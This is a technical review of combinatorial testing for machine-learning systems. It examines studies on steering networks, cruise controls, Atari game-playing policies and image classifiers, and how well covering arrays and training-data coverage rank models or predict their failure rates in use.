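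The factors were seven ways of altering a photograph: blur, brightness, contrast, rotation, scaling, shearing and shifting. Each had ten values, such as rotations of 3 to 30 degrees. The researchers picked 19 photographs, one from each range of steering angles in the competition's test data, and generated a separate pairwise array for each. Each row of an array set a value for every factor, so a test photograph could be altered in up to seven ways at once. The arrays had 33 to 126 rows each, giving 2,046 altered photographs in total.

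A network passed a test if the alterations changed its steering angle by no more than 2.5 degrees (0.1 on a scale where −1 is 25 degrees to the left and 1 is 25 degrees to the right). Rambo did better than both other networks on 18 of the 19 photographs. Chauffeur failed more than half the tests on seven photographs, and Autumn on six.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues report no significance test, but the result is too one-sided to be luck. The altered versions of one photograph are not independent, so counting each photograph as one observation is safer. If Rambo and one of its rivals were equally stable, the chance that one or the other would be more stable on at least 18 of 19 photographs would be below 0.01%.

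The tests found a real difference between the networks, but not in accuracy. The competition ranked networks by root-mean-square error, a kind of average distance between the predicted and recorded steering angles. Autumn's error was 0.04, while Rambo and Chauffeur both had 0.06. The pairwise tests ranked Rambo ahead of the more accurate Autumn, and found a large gap between Rambo and Chauffeur, whose errors were equal.

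This can happen because the oracle compares each network's prediction with that network's prediction for the unaltered photograph, not with the correct angle. A network that always steered straight ahead would therefore pass all 2,046 tests. For one photograph, the recorded angle was between −0.9 and −0.8. Autumn predicted −0.83, which is in that range. Rambo predicted −0.62, an error of at least 4.5 degrees. Rambo still passed every test on that photograph in which its prediction stayed between −0.72 and −0.52, and all of those predictions were wrong by at least two degrees.

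Accuracy on ordinary photographs is only part of a controller's quality, so the ranking could still be right. If Autumn's steering changes sharply whenever the picture gets brighter, it may well be the worse controller on a sunny day. The study cannot show this because it has no correct angles for the altered photographs. Some alterations may also change the correct angle, since moving the camera sideways changes its view of the road.

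The researchers therefore tried another oracle, which reports a failure when the highest and lowest of the three predictions differ by more than a set limit. With a limit of 2.5 degrees, 85% of the altered photographs failed, compared with 32% at 7.5 degrees. This oracle works without the correct angle, but it cannot rank the networks because a disagreement does not show which network is wrong.

The choice of values also depended on the networks. Before building an array, the researchers applied each of the 70 alterations individually and kept only those that changed no network's output by more than 0.1. For the photograph just described, Rambo tolerated 57 alterations, Chauffeur 48 and Autumn 33, and all three tolerated 28. Rambo therefore ranked first before the researchers combined any alterations. The filter avoids unrealistic pictures, but it also removes the conditions in which the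 least stable network fails most easily. Adding a fourth network could change the array used to test the other three.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues did not try an equal number of random combinations. With gaps this large, Rambo would probably have come first on those as well.

### Fifty broken cruise controls

A tester can deliberately break a copy of a controller to be sure that the copy is worse than the original. Software engineers do this in *mutation testing*, where they plant faults in copies of a program and measure the *mutation score*, the share of faulty copies that a set of tests exposes.

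In *SOTIF-Compliant Scenario Generation Using Semi-Concrete Scenarios and Parameter Sampling*, Birkemeyer, Fuchs and colleagues tested versions of an adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the vehicle ahead. They built the controller in Simulink, an engineering modelling program, rather than training it. They used another program to make 50 copies with random faults and ran the tests in a driving simulator.

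The researchers asked how to choose values for continuous factors such as speed. Usually, each factor is divided into ranges, three in this study, and an expert picks one fixed value for each. The researchers compared this method with two alternatives. One keeps the ranges but draws a new random value from the assigned range for every test. The other leaves continuous factors out of the array and draws their values from the whole range, which takes fewer tests. They repeated the random draws ten times. The p-values in the table compare each alternative's mutation scores with those of the fixed values.

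| Continuous values | Tests at strength 1 | p-value | Tests at strength 2 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed by an expert | 7 | – | 80 | – |
| Random within each range | 7 | 6.9% | 80 | below 0.5% |
| Random within the whole range | 5 | 4.2% | 30 | 100% |

Both alternatives exposed more faulty copies than the fixed values at strength one, where each value has to occur only once. At strength two, random values within each range were clearly better than fixed ones. Thirty tests with values from the whole range did about as well as 80 with fixed values, although ten repetitions are too few to show that the two sets are equally effective.

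The paper gives ten p-values, including those for comparisons between the two alternatives and for a variant discussed below. Only two remain significant after Holm's correction for all ten. Both favour random values within each range at strength two, one over fixed values and the other over the set of 30 tests. The second comparison is between 80 tests and 30, so the larger number of tests may explain the difference.

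This supports drawing a new concrete test for each row, instead of using the same speed for every row marked "medium". It is weaker evidence for the array itself. Birkemeyer and colleagues found that the pairwise sets exposed more faulty copies than the sets of five or seven tests, but this is expected because the pairwise sets had many more tests. They did not compare the pairwise sets with 80 scenarios in which every factor was random.

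NIST summarises a 2023 study in which Klück, Li and colleagues compared combinatorial testing of driving systems with random testing and search-based testing, which uses earlier results to look for failures. Combinatorial tests of strength three found every type of fault on the researchers' list. Random and search-based testing did not do so in every experiment, though all the methods could reveal faulty behaviour. Of these studies, this one gives the best support for covering arrays, but it compared testing methods rather than controllers.

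A mutation score gives some information about ranking, because a test that exposes a faulty copy has correctly distinguished a worse controller from a better one. Leaving aside some outliers, the test sets in this study exposed at least half of the 50 faulty copies. But the score does not show whether the tests would rank two faulty copies correctly, and a copy that fails one test counts the same as a copy that fails all of them.

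The result may not carry over to learned controllers either. If a faulty cruise control crashes in a scenario that the original handles, and the simulator repeats both runs exactly, one test shows that the two differ. But a lane keeper trained on half the data may fail only a little more often in every condition. Suppose two lane keepers fail on 10% and 20% of drives, and each is tested on nine random drives of its own. The better one will have fewer failures in only 60% of such experiments, the same number in 23%, and more in 17%.

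### Which tests separate controllers

Birkemeyer and colleagues also tried to avoid useless tests by drawing new values for a scenario, up to 50 times, if no object came into view of the car's sensor within the first ten seconds. A cruise control with nothing ahead of it has little to react to, so a faulty copy and the original will usually behave alike. The change significantly improved only the set of five tests (p = 3%), and that improvement was not significant after Holm's correction. Larger sets probably had enough scenarios with something ahead of the car anyway.

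In any comparison of two controllers, a test that both pass or both fail leaves the difference between their failure counts unchanged, which is why McNemar's test excludes it.

With more than two controllers, a test can separate some pairs and not others. If *f* out of *m* controllers fail a test, it separates *f* × (*m* − *f*) pairs. Twenty controllers form 190 pairs:

| Controllers that fail the test | Pairs separated |
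|---|---|
| 0 or 20 | 0 |
| 1 or 19 | 19 |
| 5 or 15 | 75 |
| 10 | 100 |

The most useful tests for ranking are therefore those that about half of the controllers fail. Neither a clear, straight road in daylight nor a road too foggy for any camera to see the markings does much to separate competent lane keepers. A covering array contains both kinds of test if the ODD includes those conditions, because its generator selects tests only by the combinations of values they cover.

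Tests that every controller passes still matter for measuring failure rates. Suppose lane keeper A fails one of the nine tests, B fails two others, and both pass the remaining six. Their failure rates are 11% and 22%. If the tester deletes the six tests that both passed, the order stays the same, but the rates rise to 33% and 67% and the gap triples. Testers who use a set of deliberately difficult tests should therefore not report the results as failure rates for the whole ODD. They also should not drop a condition from future comparisons just because every controller passed it once, since intermittent failures are easy to miss.

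A test can separate two controllers but rank them in the wrong order. For example, the better lane keeper may have a weakness on wet, gentle curves that the worse one lacks. Exam designers face the same problem when strong students get a question wrong more often than weak ones. To find such questions, they check whether students who get a question right also tend to do well on the rest of the exam. A tester could do the same with a few dozen controllers, but three steering networks are far too few.

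### Tests chosen by several game-playing agents

*Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (Betten, Mazouni and colleagues, 2025) presents Multi-Policy Test Case Selection (MPTCS), a method that uses a group of trained controllers, called *policies* in this field, to choose tests. The method is relevant here because it is meant to produce a fixed set of tests that developers can reuse on any policy for the same task, although it does not build covering arrays.

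The researchers used simplified versions of four Atari games: Asterix, Breakout, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Each test is a situation in the game and a number that fixes all later random events. The policies also always choose the action they rate highest, so a policy gets the same result every time it runs the same test. A policy fails a test if the game ends within ten steps.

Each policy in a selection group plays every candidate test. A test's difficulty score is the share of policies that fail it, or zero if all of them fail. MPTCS then places the test on a two-dimensional grid, whose axes measure how much the policies' games differ from one another and how confident the policies are in their choice of action. MPTCS keeps only the most difficult test in each square, so that the final set isn't many versions of one situation.

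The rule about tests that every policy fails turned out to matter, because such tests raise every policy's failure count without helping to tell the policies apart. Betten and colleagues took some of their candidate tests from MDPFuzz, a program that repeatedly alters game situations in search of failures, and checked what share of the failures at least one policy could avoid. The share was 89% in Seaquest but only 38% in Space Invaders. They suspect that many of the remaining failures are impossible for any player to avoid.

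Betten and colleagues found that tests selected using a group of policies were harder for other policies than tests that a single policy had failed. They ran both kinds on 20 policies that had played no part in the selection. In Seaquest, with candidate tests from an evolutionary search, the 20 policies failed 77% of the single-policy tests and 92% of those selected using a group of 15 policies. Across the four games and both sources of candidates, the failure rate was 5 to 23 percentage points higher on the group-selected tests.

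These tests are too hard for ranking policies, though. With 15 policies in the group, a test scores highest when 14 of them fail it, but it then separates only 14 of the 105 pairs of policies. A test that seven fail separates 56 pairs, but MPTCS would discard it if a harder one fell in the same square of the grid. A tester who wants to rank policies could keep the grid and replace the difficulty score with the number of pairs a test separates, *f* × (*m* − *f*), where *f* is the number of policies that fail the test and *m* is the number in the group.

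The study also includes a misleading result. To check the grid, the researchers made another test set from the 2,500 most difficult candidates, whatever square they fell in. In Asterix, the 20 policies failed 95% of their runs on this set, and a single policy accounted for 91% of all the passes. That policy passed about 2,275 of the tests (91%), while the others passed an average of about 12 each (0.5%).

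The researchers had chosen all 20 policies from the strongest they had trained, and the average Asterix scores of all the trained policies lay between 60 and 75 points. The huge gap in test results therefore can't reflect a similar gap in quality. The likely explanation is that many of the 2,500 tests were almost the same situation, which this one policy happened to handle. With the grid, the policies passed almost equal numbers of tests. The first result would have been overwhelmingly significant by the textbook calculation for 2,500 independent tests.

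Betten and colleagues did not check whether the policies ranked in the same order on the tests as by average score, although they had measured each policy's average over 1,000 games. With 20 policies, the correlation between the two rankings would have to be at least about 0.45 to be significant at the 5% level. The policies were also so similar in strength that there was little to rank. The researchers could have included weaker policies with almost no extra work by using copies saved earlier in training.

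The study also does not compare the selected tests with random situations from ordinary games. Random situations would be far easier for such strong policies, so most would probably not distinguish one policy from another. A selected set could well rank policies with fewer tests, but this experiment does not measure how many fewer.

### Tests aimed at one controller

A fair comparison of controllers needs tests that do not favour any of them. Betten and colleagues used MDPFuzz to search for failures of their best policy, so that policy failed every test the search produced. In Breakout, the 20 other policies failed only 23.5% of the single-policy tests from this search, and a comparison using those tests would have ranked the best policy last.

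Searching separately for each controller's failures does not solve the problem. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) used three search methods to test one policy that lands a simulated spacecraft, varying the initial push on the craft. Random testing showed that the policy was especially unsafe when the push was downwards and to the right, while an evolutionary search and a fuzzing search found other clusters of failures. If three methods find different clusters of failures in one policy, separate searches on two policies will give failure counts that depend on which inputs each search happened to test.

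*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* generates tests from a search program that finds its own way to complete the task. Wherever the program hits a dead end and has to backtrack, the tests put the agent in a similarly dangerous situation and record how well it escapes. Because the tests aren't based on any agent's failures, they allow a fair comparison of several agents.

Covering arrays have this advantage too, as long as the tester chooses the factors and values without looking at the controllers' results. The filter in the steering study broke this condition. Testers usually add factors after a failure, which can also break it. If lane keeper A fails on a wet road and the tester adds "wet" as a value, the new array will test A's weakness more thoroughly than B's unnoticed weaknesses. The tester can still use the new array to improve A, but a fair comparison needs an array chosen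 for both.

### An experiment that would settle the question

The missing experiment could be run in simulation. A team could train lane-keeping networks on all, half and a tenth of the available images, with ten random seeds for each amount. Results vary by seed, so a network trained on less data may not be worse. The team would therefore have to find out which networks are actually better by running each one on many random drives. With 2,000 drives per network, the team could measure a failure rate of about 20% to within roughly two percentage points.

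The team would then generate many randomised arrays, run the networks on each one, and count how often an array ranks two networks correctly. It would do the same with random test sets of the same size. To study the effect of domain size, it would repeat everything in a larger ODD. It would also measure the true order again there, since extra conditions such as snow may affect some networks more than others.

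Suppose lane keeper A never fails and lane keeper B fails in only one situation. The table gives the probability that the tests show B to be worse, for the small domain of 81 cells and the large one of about a million, if the generator shuffles each factor's values at random. If B's failures are consistent, this probability equals the coverage calculated earlier.

| B fails on | Small domain: array of 9 | Small domain: 9 random tests | Large domain: array of 24 | Large domain: 24 random tests |
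|---|---|---|---|---|
| every drive in rain at dusk | 100% | 65% | 100% | 79% |
| three in ten drives in rain at dusk | 30% | 26% | at most 41% | 37% |
| every drive in rain at dusk on a sharp curve | 33% | 29% | at most 37.5% | 31% |

The array is much better than random tests only in the top row, where two factors together always cause a failure. The faults that engineers plant in a cruise control may often be of this kind, which would help explain why combinatorial tests find them well. If B fails on only some of the rainy drives at dusk, or only on those with sharp curves, the array loses most of its advantage.

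Using a larger domain changes the results less than one might expect. The arrays and the random tests both do somewhat better in the two lower rows, but only because there are 24 tests instead of nine. How well an array ranks learned controllers therefore depends mainly on whether the controllers' failures are consistent and involve few factors.

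## Does coverage of the training data predict how well a model performs?

Coverage of the training data can show where a model is likely to do worse, but it does not reliably predict how much worse. Testers measure it by counting the t-way combinations in the training data rather than in the tests. If a lane keeper's training images include no foggy nights, its makers have reason to expect problems on foggy nights before they run any test drives. Most of the evidence comes from classifiers, which assign an image or a record to a category. They often make more errors on combinations missing from the training data. In the most detailed experiment, however, most errors occurred on images that contained none of these missing combinations.

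### Comparing training data with deployment data

Ordinary t-way coverage compares a data set with every possible combination, including many that the model will never meet. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, compared two data sets with each other instead. Their measure, *set-difference coverage*, is the share of the t-way combinations in the deployment data that are absent from the training data. If *D* and *T* are the sets of combinations in the deployment and training data, it equals

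|*D* ∖ *T*| / |*D*|,

where *D* ∖ *T* contains the combinations in *D* that are not in *T*. Despite the measure's name, a low value is good. Zero means that the training data contained every combination in the deployment data.

Suppose a lane-keeping controller was trained on 10,000 images, and its developers then collect 1,000 images on the roads where it will drive. They record two factors, weather and lighting.

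| Combination | Training images | Deployment images |
|---|---|---|
| clear, day | 5,000 | 600 |
| clear, dusk | 800 | 0 |
| clear, night | 2,000 | 250 |
| rain, day | 1,500 | 100 |
| rain, dusk | 690 | 0 |
| rain, night | 0 | 40 |
| fog, day | 10 | 0 |
| fog, dusk | 0 | 0 |
| fog, night | 0 | 10 |

Two of the five combinations in the deployment images, rain at night and fog at night, are missing from the training images, so the set-difference coverage is 2/5, or 40%. Checking each factor separately would not have revealed the gap, because rain, fog and night each appear in the training images.

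The measure depends on the order of the two data sets. Three of the six training combinations do not occur in deployment, so the reverse measure is 50%. This is not a concern here, because it only means that the network was trained on some conditions it will not encounter.

The 40% figure also gives every combination the same weight, however often it occurs in deployment. Only 50 of the 1,000 deployment images have a missing combination, so failing on all of them would lower the network's accuracy by five percentage points.

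### Aircraft in two parts of California

Lanus and colleagues illustrated the measure with aerial images that a model had to classify by whether they showed an aircraft. About 22,000 images came from Southern California and about 10,000 from Northern California (Cody, Adams and colleagues, 2020, *Artificial Intelligence Certification in Operational Environments*). Lanus and colleagues described each image by twelve colour factors, the mean and variance of its red, green, blue, hue, saturation and brightness, and divided each factor into three ranges. They counted only pairs of a colour range and a class ("plane" or "no plane"), which gives 12 × 3 × 2 = 72 possible pairs.

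The southern images contained 60 of these pairs and the northern images 67, with 59 in common. The northern set covered 98% of the southern pairs, but the southern set, with twice as many images, covered only 88% of the northern pairs. A model trained in the south reached 93% accuracy in the north, five points below the researchers' target. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Lanus, Lee and Freeman, 2024) reports no such drop for a model trained in the north and used in the south.

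Coverage matched the direction of the drop, but this is only one pair of regions, and a random guess would have been right half the time. The percentages also depend on overlapping factors. Four of the eight pairs missing from the south combine planes with little red, little green, little blue or low brightness, which largely describe the same dark images. Removing the six red, green and blue factors would lower the set-difference coverage from 12% to 9% for the same images.

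Cody and colleagues then tried to close the gap by adding northern images with missing five-way combinations to the training data. With 146 such images, accuracy in the north rose to 96%, compared with 95% for the same number of random northern images. With a second set of 157 images, chosen for missing combinations without considering the class, accuracy reached 97%, again compared with 95%.

The comparison favours the selected images because the researchers tested each model on the northern images they had not added to its training data, so choosing unusual images for training also removed them from the test. If the model would have misclassified all 146, removing them from about 10,000 test images would raise its accuracy by 1.4 points even if it learned nothing from them. That could explain all of the first selection's advantage and most of the second's.

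### Rotated digits

In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) ran a more detailed experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained a network on 9,000 upright digits and tested it on digits rotated by 15 to 90 degrees. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether its shape has a closed loop, the average brightness of its pixels, and its region. To define the regions, they used a second network to compress each image into a few numbers, then divided a two-dimensional map of the results into 25 squares. An image's region is the square it falls in.

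The table shows set-difference coverage for pairs in both directions. The last three columns split the images into those with at least one pair missing from the training data and those with none.

| Rotation | Accuracy | Rotated pairs absent from training | Training pairs absent from rotated images | Images with a missing pair | Accuracy on those images | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
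| 15° | 95% | 7% | 4% | 2% | 81% | 96% |
| 30° | 75% | 5% | 6% | 4% | 51% | 76% |
| 45° | 44% | 10% | 9% | 17% | 18% | 49% |
| 60° | 27% | 7% | 15% | 21% | 10% | 31% |
| 75° | 20% | 7% | 25% | 25% | 9% | 24% |
| 90° | 17% | 9% | 28% | 32% | 9% | 21% |

Set-difference coverage as defined in 2021 stays between 5% and 10% while accuracy falls from 95% to 17%. The reverse measure rises steadily as accuracy falls, which is why the researchers claim that coverage correlates with error. They say this rebuts a 2019 critique by Zenan Li and others, who found no such correlation for coverage inside neural networks.

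The share of images with a missing pair correlates even more strongly with accuracy, at about −0.97. This measure reflects how often the missing pairs occur, which the set difference ignores. But the correlation is based on only six angles, and anything that grows with rotation would correlate with accuracy here. Cody and colleagues also found no correlation without the region factor, because rotating a digit hardly changes its loop or its brightness.

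Missing pairs were a good indicator that an image was difficult. At 30 degrees, the network correctly classified 51% of the images with a missing pair, compared with 76% of the others. A tester can use images with missing pairs to build a hard test set. The absence of missing pairs was a much weaker indicator that an image was easy. Accuracy on images without missing pairs fell to 21% at 90 degrees, and these images accounted for about 65% to 93% of all errors, depending on the angle.

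The researchers also compared two training sets. The first network learned from 9,000 digits rotated by 15 degrees, and the second from 4,000 digits at each of 0, 15 and 30 degrees. Both were 99% accurate on new digits at 15 degrees. On digits at 30, 45 and 60 degrees, the first classified about 73% correctly and the second about 85%, although their set-difference coverage was almost the same, at 7.8% and 7.0%.

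Better coverage explains little of this gain. Only 4.5% of the test images had a pair missing from the first training set, and classifying all of them correctly would have added about three points. The second network was also trained on a third more images, including 30-degree digits, which made up a third of the test. The experiment had 10,000 images per angle and tested on 10,000 at 30 degrees, so the test apparently included the 4,000 that the second network was trained on.

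When Cody and colleagues retrained the upright-digit network only on rotated images with missing pairs, its accuracy did not improve. Mixing 50 or 100 of these images into a random sample gave worse results than the random sample alone. Sampling more broadly, from any region that contained such an image, helped. They suggest that the images with missing pairs were edge cases, too unusual for the network to learn much from them about typical rotated digits. For the lane keeper, this is a reason to collect varied images from rainy and foggy nights rather than only the most unusual ones.

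### Why the reverse measure can mislead

*Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification* (Cody and Freeman, 2023) tested whether coverage anticipates errors on six public data sets, including measurements of wine, rice grains and tumours. Cody and Freeman trained three kinds of classifier and split the test records into those each classifier got right and those it got wrong. For each group, they calculated the share of combinations in the training data that were missing from the group. They used this measure, rather than the share of the group's combinations missing from the training data, because it had correlated better with error in earlier work. The share differed between the two groups in nearly every case, which they took as evidence that coverage can anticipate error.

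The sizes of the groups could produce the same result. One classifier was 92% accurate on rice, so it got about 701 of the 762 test records right and 61 wrong. Sixty-one records will usually contain fewer combinations than 701, even if the errors are random. This would also explain why the difference between the groups grew with accuracy. The only classifier with almost no difference was 48% accurate, so its two groups were nearly equal in size. A fairer comparison would draw samples of equal size from both groups.

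Cody and Freeman also tried metric learning, which transforms the data to move different classes further apart. The best of three methods increased the difference between the groups in 10 of 18 cases, left it about the same in five and reduced it in three, all on the rice data. The methods used all the data, including the test records and their correct classes, so the improvement may be smaller on new data. Coverage was still considerably more useful on some data sets than on others.

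### How often a combination appears

Set-difference coverage counts a combination as covered after a single example. In the lane-keeping table, adding one image of a rainy night and one of a foggy night would reduce the measure from 40% to zero, but two images among 10,002 would barely change the network.

Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) identify a central difference between testing software and training a model. One test can expose a fault that a combination of input values always triggers, but a model learns from repeated examples. They developed measures of how often each combination appears and studied the effect of *skew*, where some combinations are much more common than others. In a pilot on one public data set with several classical learning algorithms, skew sometimes improved performance and sometimes reduced it. Adding data did not always remove these effects, and standard measures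 of feature importance did not predict them.

Skewed training data may help when the skew matches the conditions of use. Clear days make up half of the lane keeper's training images and 60% of its deployment images. Giving all nine combinations equal shares would cut clear days to 11% of the training images, which might lower average accuracy while improving performance on foggy nights. Whether to balance the data therefore depends on which of these matters more to the team.

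A coverage measure could also require a minimum number of examples. DataEval, a software library for checking data sets, by default treats an image as covered only if there are 20 similar images, and its documentation cites a recommended minimum of 20 to 50. It judges similarity by a model's internal representation of the images, not by named factors. This avoids choosing factors, but the gaps it finds have no names like "fog at night", so it is harder to know what data to collect.

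A training set can sometimes work with few examples of each combination. In *A Combinatorial Approach to Synthetic Data Generation for Machine Learning*, Khadka, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026) compressed tables of customer and financial data into a few features, built combinations of those features, and converted each combination into an artificial record. In 11 of 16 cases, models trained on these records came within 5% of the accuracy achieved with real data. In one example, 1,176 artificial records replaced 39,073 real ones.

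This doesn't show that 1,176 records are enough to learn the task, because the network that produced them had first learned from all 39,073. The researchers describe the example as three-way sampling, but its four features had seven, seven, four and six values, which gives 1,176 possible combinations (7 × 7 × 4 × 6). The set was therefore large enough to include every combination of all four features.

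Badorf, Durso and colleagues (2026) also studied frequency in *Explainable Validation and Feature Reduction in Machine Learning*, a paper at the 2026 workshop on combinatorial testing. They looked for combinations that distinguish one class from another by being more common in it, and examined how these combinations in the training and validation data affect the trained model. Their main reported result was that, for choosing features, the method performed about as well as principal component analysis, a standard technique, and was easier to explain.

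### Operating envelopes and the choice of factors

*Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* (Lanus and Freeman, May 2025) proposes using the combinations in the training data to estimate a model's *operating envelope*, the conditions in which its performance is known. The envelope describes where the makers have some reason, based on the training data, to expect the system to work, whereas an operational design domain (ODD) states where they intend it to work. Slides by Lanus and colleagues from 2024 give the example of a model trained in the desert whose owner wants to use it in the Arctic. After comparing data from the two environments, the owner could use the model, choose another one, collect more data, or have a person supervise the model in conditions the training data doesn't cover.

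Lanus and Freeman's small example shows why a list of gaps needs interpretation. Four animals (an orca, a wolf, an otter and an owl) are described by three two-valued features: whether they have hair, whether they bear live young, and whether they live in the ocean or the woods. The animals cover 10 of the 12 possible pairs of feature values. The two missing pairs count equally in the coverage score, but having hair without bearing live young occurs in nature only in the platypus and echidnas, while living in the ocean without bearing live young is true of most fish.

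Some factors may not matter to the model. To find out which do, Lanus and colleagues used satellite images with labelled aircraft. They removed chosen combinations from the training data, trained a new model on the rest, and compared its performance on test images with and without those combinations. They kept the size of the training set and the training method the same. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers created the gaps themselves.

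Landscape type, hour of day and image resolution affected both precision (the share of reported aircraft that were real) and recall (the share of real aircraft that the model found). Season affected only recall, and the satellite's viewing angle affected neither. After Holm's correction for these ten comparisons, only landscape and hour remained significant. For this model, a gap in landscapes therefore deserves more attention than a gap in viewing angles, which may be harmless. The p-values do not measure how much each gap reduces accuracy.

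A model may also rely on something that nobody recorded. The slides describe a classifier meant to tell huskies from wolves that learned to detect snow instead, because its training data lacked huskies in snow. Coverage would reveal this gap if "snow" were a factor, but if the only recorded factors were the animal and the time of day, the training data could have full coverage and the model would still fail. DataEval's *Dataset Bias and Coverage* gives a similar example, in which models recognise cows by the grass around them. A lane keeper could learn to follow a guardrail instead of the lane markings, and covering every combination of weather and lighting would not expose the mistake.

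### From classifiers to controllers

None of the experiments above involved a controller that acts on its surroundings. The basic warning should still apply, since a network trained without images of foggy nights has had no chance to learn how lane markings look in them. Predicting performance is harder because the controller's steering helps determine which images it receives.

Suppose human drivers record training images in all nine combinations of weather and lighting but always keep the car near the centre of the lane. With the car's position as a third factor, the recordings contain 15 pairs of values: nine of weather and lighting, three of weather and position, and three of lighting and position. If the makers compare these recordings with other human drives on the intended roads, the set-difference coverage is zero. When the network drives, it makes small steering errors and drifts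 towards the edge of the lane in every kind of weather and lighting. Its drives now contain six new pairs, so the set-difference coverage rises to 6/21, or 29%.

Another network trained on the same images might stay near the centre and keep the measure at zero. The first network's higher value is partly a result of its poor steering, so it cannot independently predict that steering. Different training seeds may make one network better than the other, but coverage calculated before either drives cannot rank them, because their training data is identical.

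Counting images also overstates the variety in a controller's training data. At 30 images per second, one ten-minute drive on a foggy night produces 18,000 images, enough to meet almost any minimum number of examples, but they may all show the same road, fog and lane markings. A team should count separate drives, and preferably separate roads, for each combination.

In reinforcement learning, the controller collects its own training data, and that data changes as the controller improves. A lane-keeping controller may often reach the edge of the lane early in training but almost never later. Coverage measured over all its training drives would include that position, even if the finished controller had learned little about recovering from it.

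For any of these controllers, the team can let the trained network drive in simulation, record the combinations it reaches, and compare them with the training data. This shows where the network needs more examples, including positions that a careful human driver would never reach. Retraining changes how the network steers, so the team has to record new drives and repeat the comparison afterward.

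## Does the pass rate on such tests say how often the controller will fail in use?

The pass rate on a covering array is a poor estimate of how often a controller will fail in use, because the array tests rare conditions about as often as common ones. Three of the nine tests for the lane keeper have fog. If only one drive in ten is foggy, fog is more than three times as common in the tests as in use. A tester who knows how often each condition occurs can correct for this, but only for conditions that the tests include.

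### Two testers and one classifier

Wiesbrock explains the objection with a classifier that recognises 95% of cat pictures and 85% of dog pictures. Its maker has promised a customer 90% accuracy, and the customer hires two testers to check. The first uses 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures and measures 94%. The second uses 100 cat pictures and 900 dog pictures and measures 86%. The first tester would accept the classifier and the second would reject it, although both measured correctly.

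Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so the accuracy there is 3/7 × 85% + 4/7 × 95% = 90.7%. Both testers could have reached this figure by weighting their results the same way.

Neither tester used a combinatorial selection, which would have done well here. Equal numbers of cats and dogs give 90%, less than a point from the true figure, because the two animals are almost equally common. The error can be much larger when some conditions are far more common than others and the model's performance varies between them. If *w*<sub>*i*</sub> is the share of use that falls in cell *i* and *θ*<sub>*i*</sub> is the failure rate in that cell, the failure rate in use is

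*θ* = Σ *w*<sub>*i*</sub> *θ*<sub>*i*</sub>.

Tests spread evenly over the cells estimate the plain average of the *θ*<sub>*i*</sub> instead. The two figures agree if all cells are equally common, or if the model fails equally often in all of them.

Results from language models show how much the second condition can matter. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) compared GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on two sets of reading questions. GPT-4o answered 90.9% of one set correctly and 55.2% of the other. By the formula above, its accuracy is about 87% for a user who asks the harder kind of question 10% of the time, and 59% for one who asks it 90% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored more evenly on the two sets, so the same change in weights made little difference to its result. The weights were assumed, not measured from what users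 ask.

### The experiments behind the objection

Wiesbrock and Großmann tested the objection on CenterNet, a network that detects objects in photographs, using images from the public COCO collection. They described the images by four classes: person, vehicle, outdoor object and accessory. They selected test images by two-way, three-way and four-way combinations of these classes, and compared the network's measured quality on these images with its quality on random samples of the same size. They repeated the selections several times.

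The combinatorial selections did not reproduce the developer's quality figures. As one would expect, the selected images resembled the training data less as the strength increased. If each class is one factor, a four-way selection must contain every combination of the four classes, however rare, while a two-way selection leaves more room for common combinations.

In the first version of the paper, Wiesbrock and Großmann concluded that such testing "does not reproduce" the usual quality figures, and the later version says that it "will never reproduce" them. The experiment used one detector and one four-class description, which cannot support so general a claim, and the formula above gives two kinds of exception. Wiesbrock's 2026 report also explains how to convert combinatorial results into estimates for actual use. The experiment supports the weaker conclusion that a tester has no reason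 to expect the two figures to agree.

The developer's accuracy figure is also a questionable standard, because it describes performance on data like the training data, and the conditions of use may differ. If a lane keeper's developer collected hardly any images of foggy nights, a test set that reproduces the developer's accuracy will have hardly any either.

The second experiment used PETA, a collection of pictures of pedestrians with labels for their attributes. The developer's accuracy for the network was about 95.5%. Wiesbrock and Großmann selected test pictures in five ways:

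- evenly across the combinations of attributes
- by how often each attribute occurs in PETA
- at random from PETA
- by their own estimates of how often each attribute occurs
- by those estimates together with estimated dependencies between attributes

Accuracy on the even selection differed clearly from the developer's. Accounting for the frequency of each attribute brought the result closer, and the frequencies from PETA and from the estimates gave similar results. Adding the dependencies brought it closer still.

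Rough estimates worked about as well as exact counts, which is encouraging because a tester will rarely have exact counts. But all the test pictures came from the training data, so the experiment did not measure performance on new pictures. The estimates came from general statistics on the web and the researchers' experience, not from PETA. They could reproduce the accuracy on PETA only if the collection resembles the population behind those statistics, or if the differences happen not to affect the network much. A new set of street pictures would have been a better test.

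Grube, Massah and colleagues (2024) report the same line of experiments in *On a Systematic Test of ML-Based Systems* and conclude more cautiously that the make-up of the test data significantly influences the results. Wiesbrock, a co-author, works for ITPower Solutions, a Berlin testing company with an interest in new test methods. The cats-and-dogs arithmetic does not depend on that interest, but the experiments would be more convincing if an independent group repeated them.

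### Modelling how often conditions occur

Wiesbrock's remedy is a *probabilistically extended ontology*, or PEON, which is a structured description of the ODD with a probability for every cell. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) likewise argues that testers of self-driving vehicles need probabilities within the ODD, not only a list of possible scenarios.

The lane keeper's larger domain has about a million cells, too many for anyone to fill in these probabilities by hand. Wiesbrock therefore starts with *marginal frequencies*, which describe one factor at a time. Each season lasts a quarter of the year, a weather service can supply the frequency of fog, and wind speeds in Germany follow a known statistical distribution.

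The tester then states how the factors depend on each other, sometimes with strict rules such as "no snow in warm weather". Suppose it snows 5% of the time and the weather is warm 60% of the time. If the two were independent, 3% of the tests would have snow in warm weather. Under the rule, the overall frequencies of snow and warm weather stay the same, but all the snow falls in the 40% of the time when it is cold, so it snows in 12.5% of cold weather.

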